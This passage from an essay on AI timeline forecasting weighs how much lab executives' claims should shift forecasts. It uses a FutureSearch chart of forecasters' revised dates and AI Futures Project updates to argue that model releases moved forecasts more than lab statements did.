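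Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the executives more credit. In the charity's *Shrinking AGI timelines*, he agrees that they are selected for optimism and want to raise money. But he points out that they have the best view of the next generation of models and, though too optimistic, have been "among the most right about recent progress". He expects progress to be slower than they say, "but maybe only by a few years".

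The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Giving executives' boasts a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which means nearly ignoring them, raises a 20 percent forecast to 22 percent. A ratio of 1.5 raises it to 27 percent. Most people's starting forecasts differ by more than those five percentage points. Narayanan and colleagues also aim their advice especially at claims about AI's effects on society, where insiders have no special knowledge, while Todd discusses what the models will be able to do.

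The disagreement is over how much a few months of private knowledge is worth. Narayanan and colleagues are right that it is worth little while progress is smooth, because outsiders can extrapolate the same trend. It is worth more when the trend changes. *Over eight months of progress in two* takes its title from the size of the jump Mythos made, and Anthropic's staff knew about that jump before the public did. In such a month, an insider could have forecast much better than an outsider, at least about what the next models would do. An outsider would still have found it hard to benefit from the insider's knowledge, because executives sound confident in ordinary months too.

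AI Futures Project takes a middle position that seems about right. Its forecasters noticed that some lab researchers they respect expected automated AI research sooner than the forecasters did, and said so in private as well as in public. The forecasters didn't give this much weight, since plenty of other researchers expect it later, but they wrote that "it does count for something". A claim that researchers also make in private, without investors present, is somewhat less likely to be a sales pitch.

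### What moved the forecasters

A record of how forecasters changed their minds can show whether they responded to what labs said or to what labs released. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting-tool company FutureSearch, charts how forecast dates have changed for 13 people, for FutureSearch itself and for Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The people include heads of labs, such as Amodei and Hassabis, and outsiders, such as Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. All the dates are for roughly the same milestone, when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

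| Period | Models | Statements from labs | How most of the forecasters who moved changed their dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | GPT-4, o1, o3 | Altman: "we know how to build AGI" | Earlier |
| Rest of 2025 | GPT-5, and agents that many users found unreliable | Anthropic expects powerful AI by early 2027 | Later |
| January to April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Some lab researchers repeat their early dates | Earlier, without exception |

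The middle row is the most useful, because the two explanations lead to different predictions there. Anthropic's date for powerful AI and Amodei's prediction about code both came out in March 2025. If forecasters had been following the labs' statements, they should have moved their forecasts to earlier dates that year. But Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Metaculus and Amodei himself all moved to later dates. Todd was the only one on the chart who moved to an earlier date.

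The other two periods fit this reading. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* links the short timelines of late 2024 and early 2025 to OpenAI's first reasoning models. Wiblin credits the turn in early 2026 mainly to Opus 4.5, which many programmers tried in December 2025 and found they could trust with whole projects. He was surprised, because developers had made no visible progress on the obstacles sceptics had been discussing, such as models' inability to keep learning on the job.

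AI Futures Project explains its forecast revisions in more detail than most. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They list new METR measurements first, then the performance of newly released models, and the opinions of lab researchers last. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

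People don't always know what changed their minds, and forecasters may prefer to credit a measurement rather than a conversation. FutureSearch also rounded every forecast to one of four dates, so the chart can't show whether someone changed their forecast a week after a release or a week after an interview. The forecasters also influence one another, so when fifteen of them move together, they provide far fewer than fifteen independent judgments, just as three chief executives aren't three independent witnesses.

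Some of the movement in forecasts is probably noise. One forecaster who commented on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) said his dates fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then took that back after looking at his numbers more closely, admitting that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". A change of a few months in one person's date means very little if that person could have given either date on the same day.

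Forecasters may also have reacted more to how models were received than to the models themselves. Wiblin's preferred measure, an index that combines about 40 benchmarks, shows AI progressing two to three times as fast from September 2024 onwards as in the previous two years, with no slowdown in 2025. GPT-5 was on trend, but many people considered it a flop. Forecasters who switched to later dates in 2025, and then back to earlier ones, might have done better to keep their original dates.

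FutureSearch comments on the chart that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next, though the comment's author admits to having a fair idea. Anyone who feels sure that the next model will shorten their forecast should shorten it now, by the amount they expect on average, and be ready to lengthen it if the model is weaker than expected.
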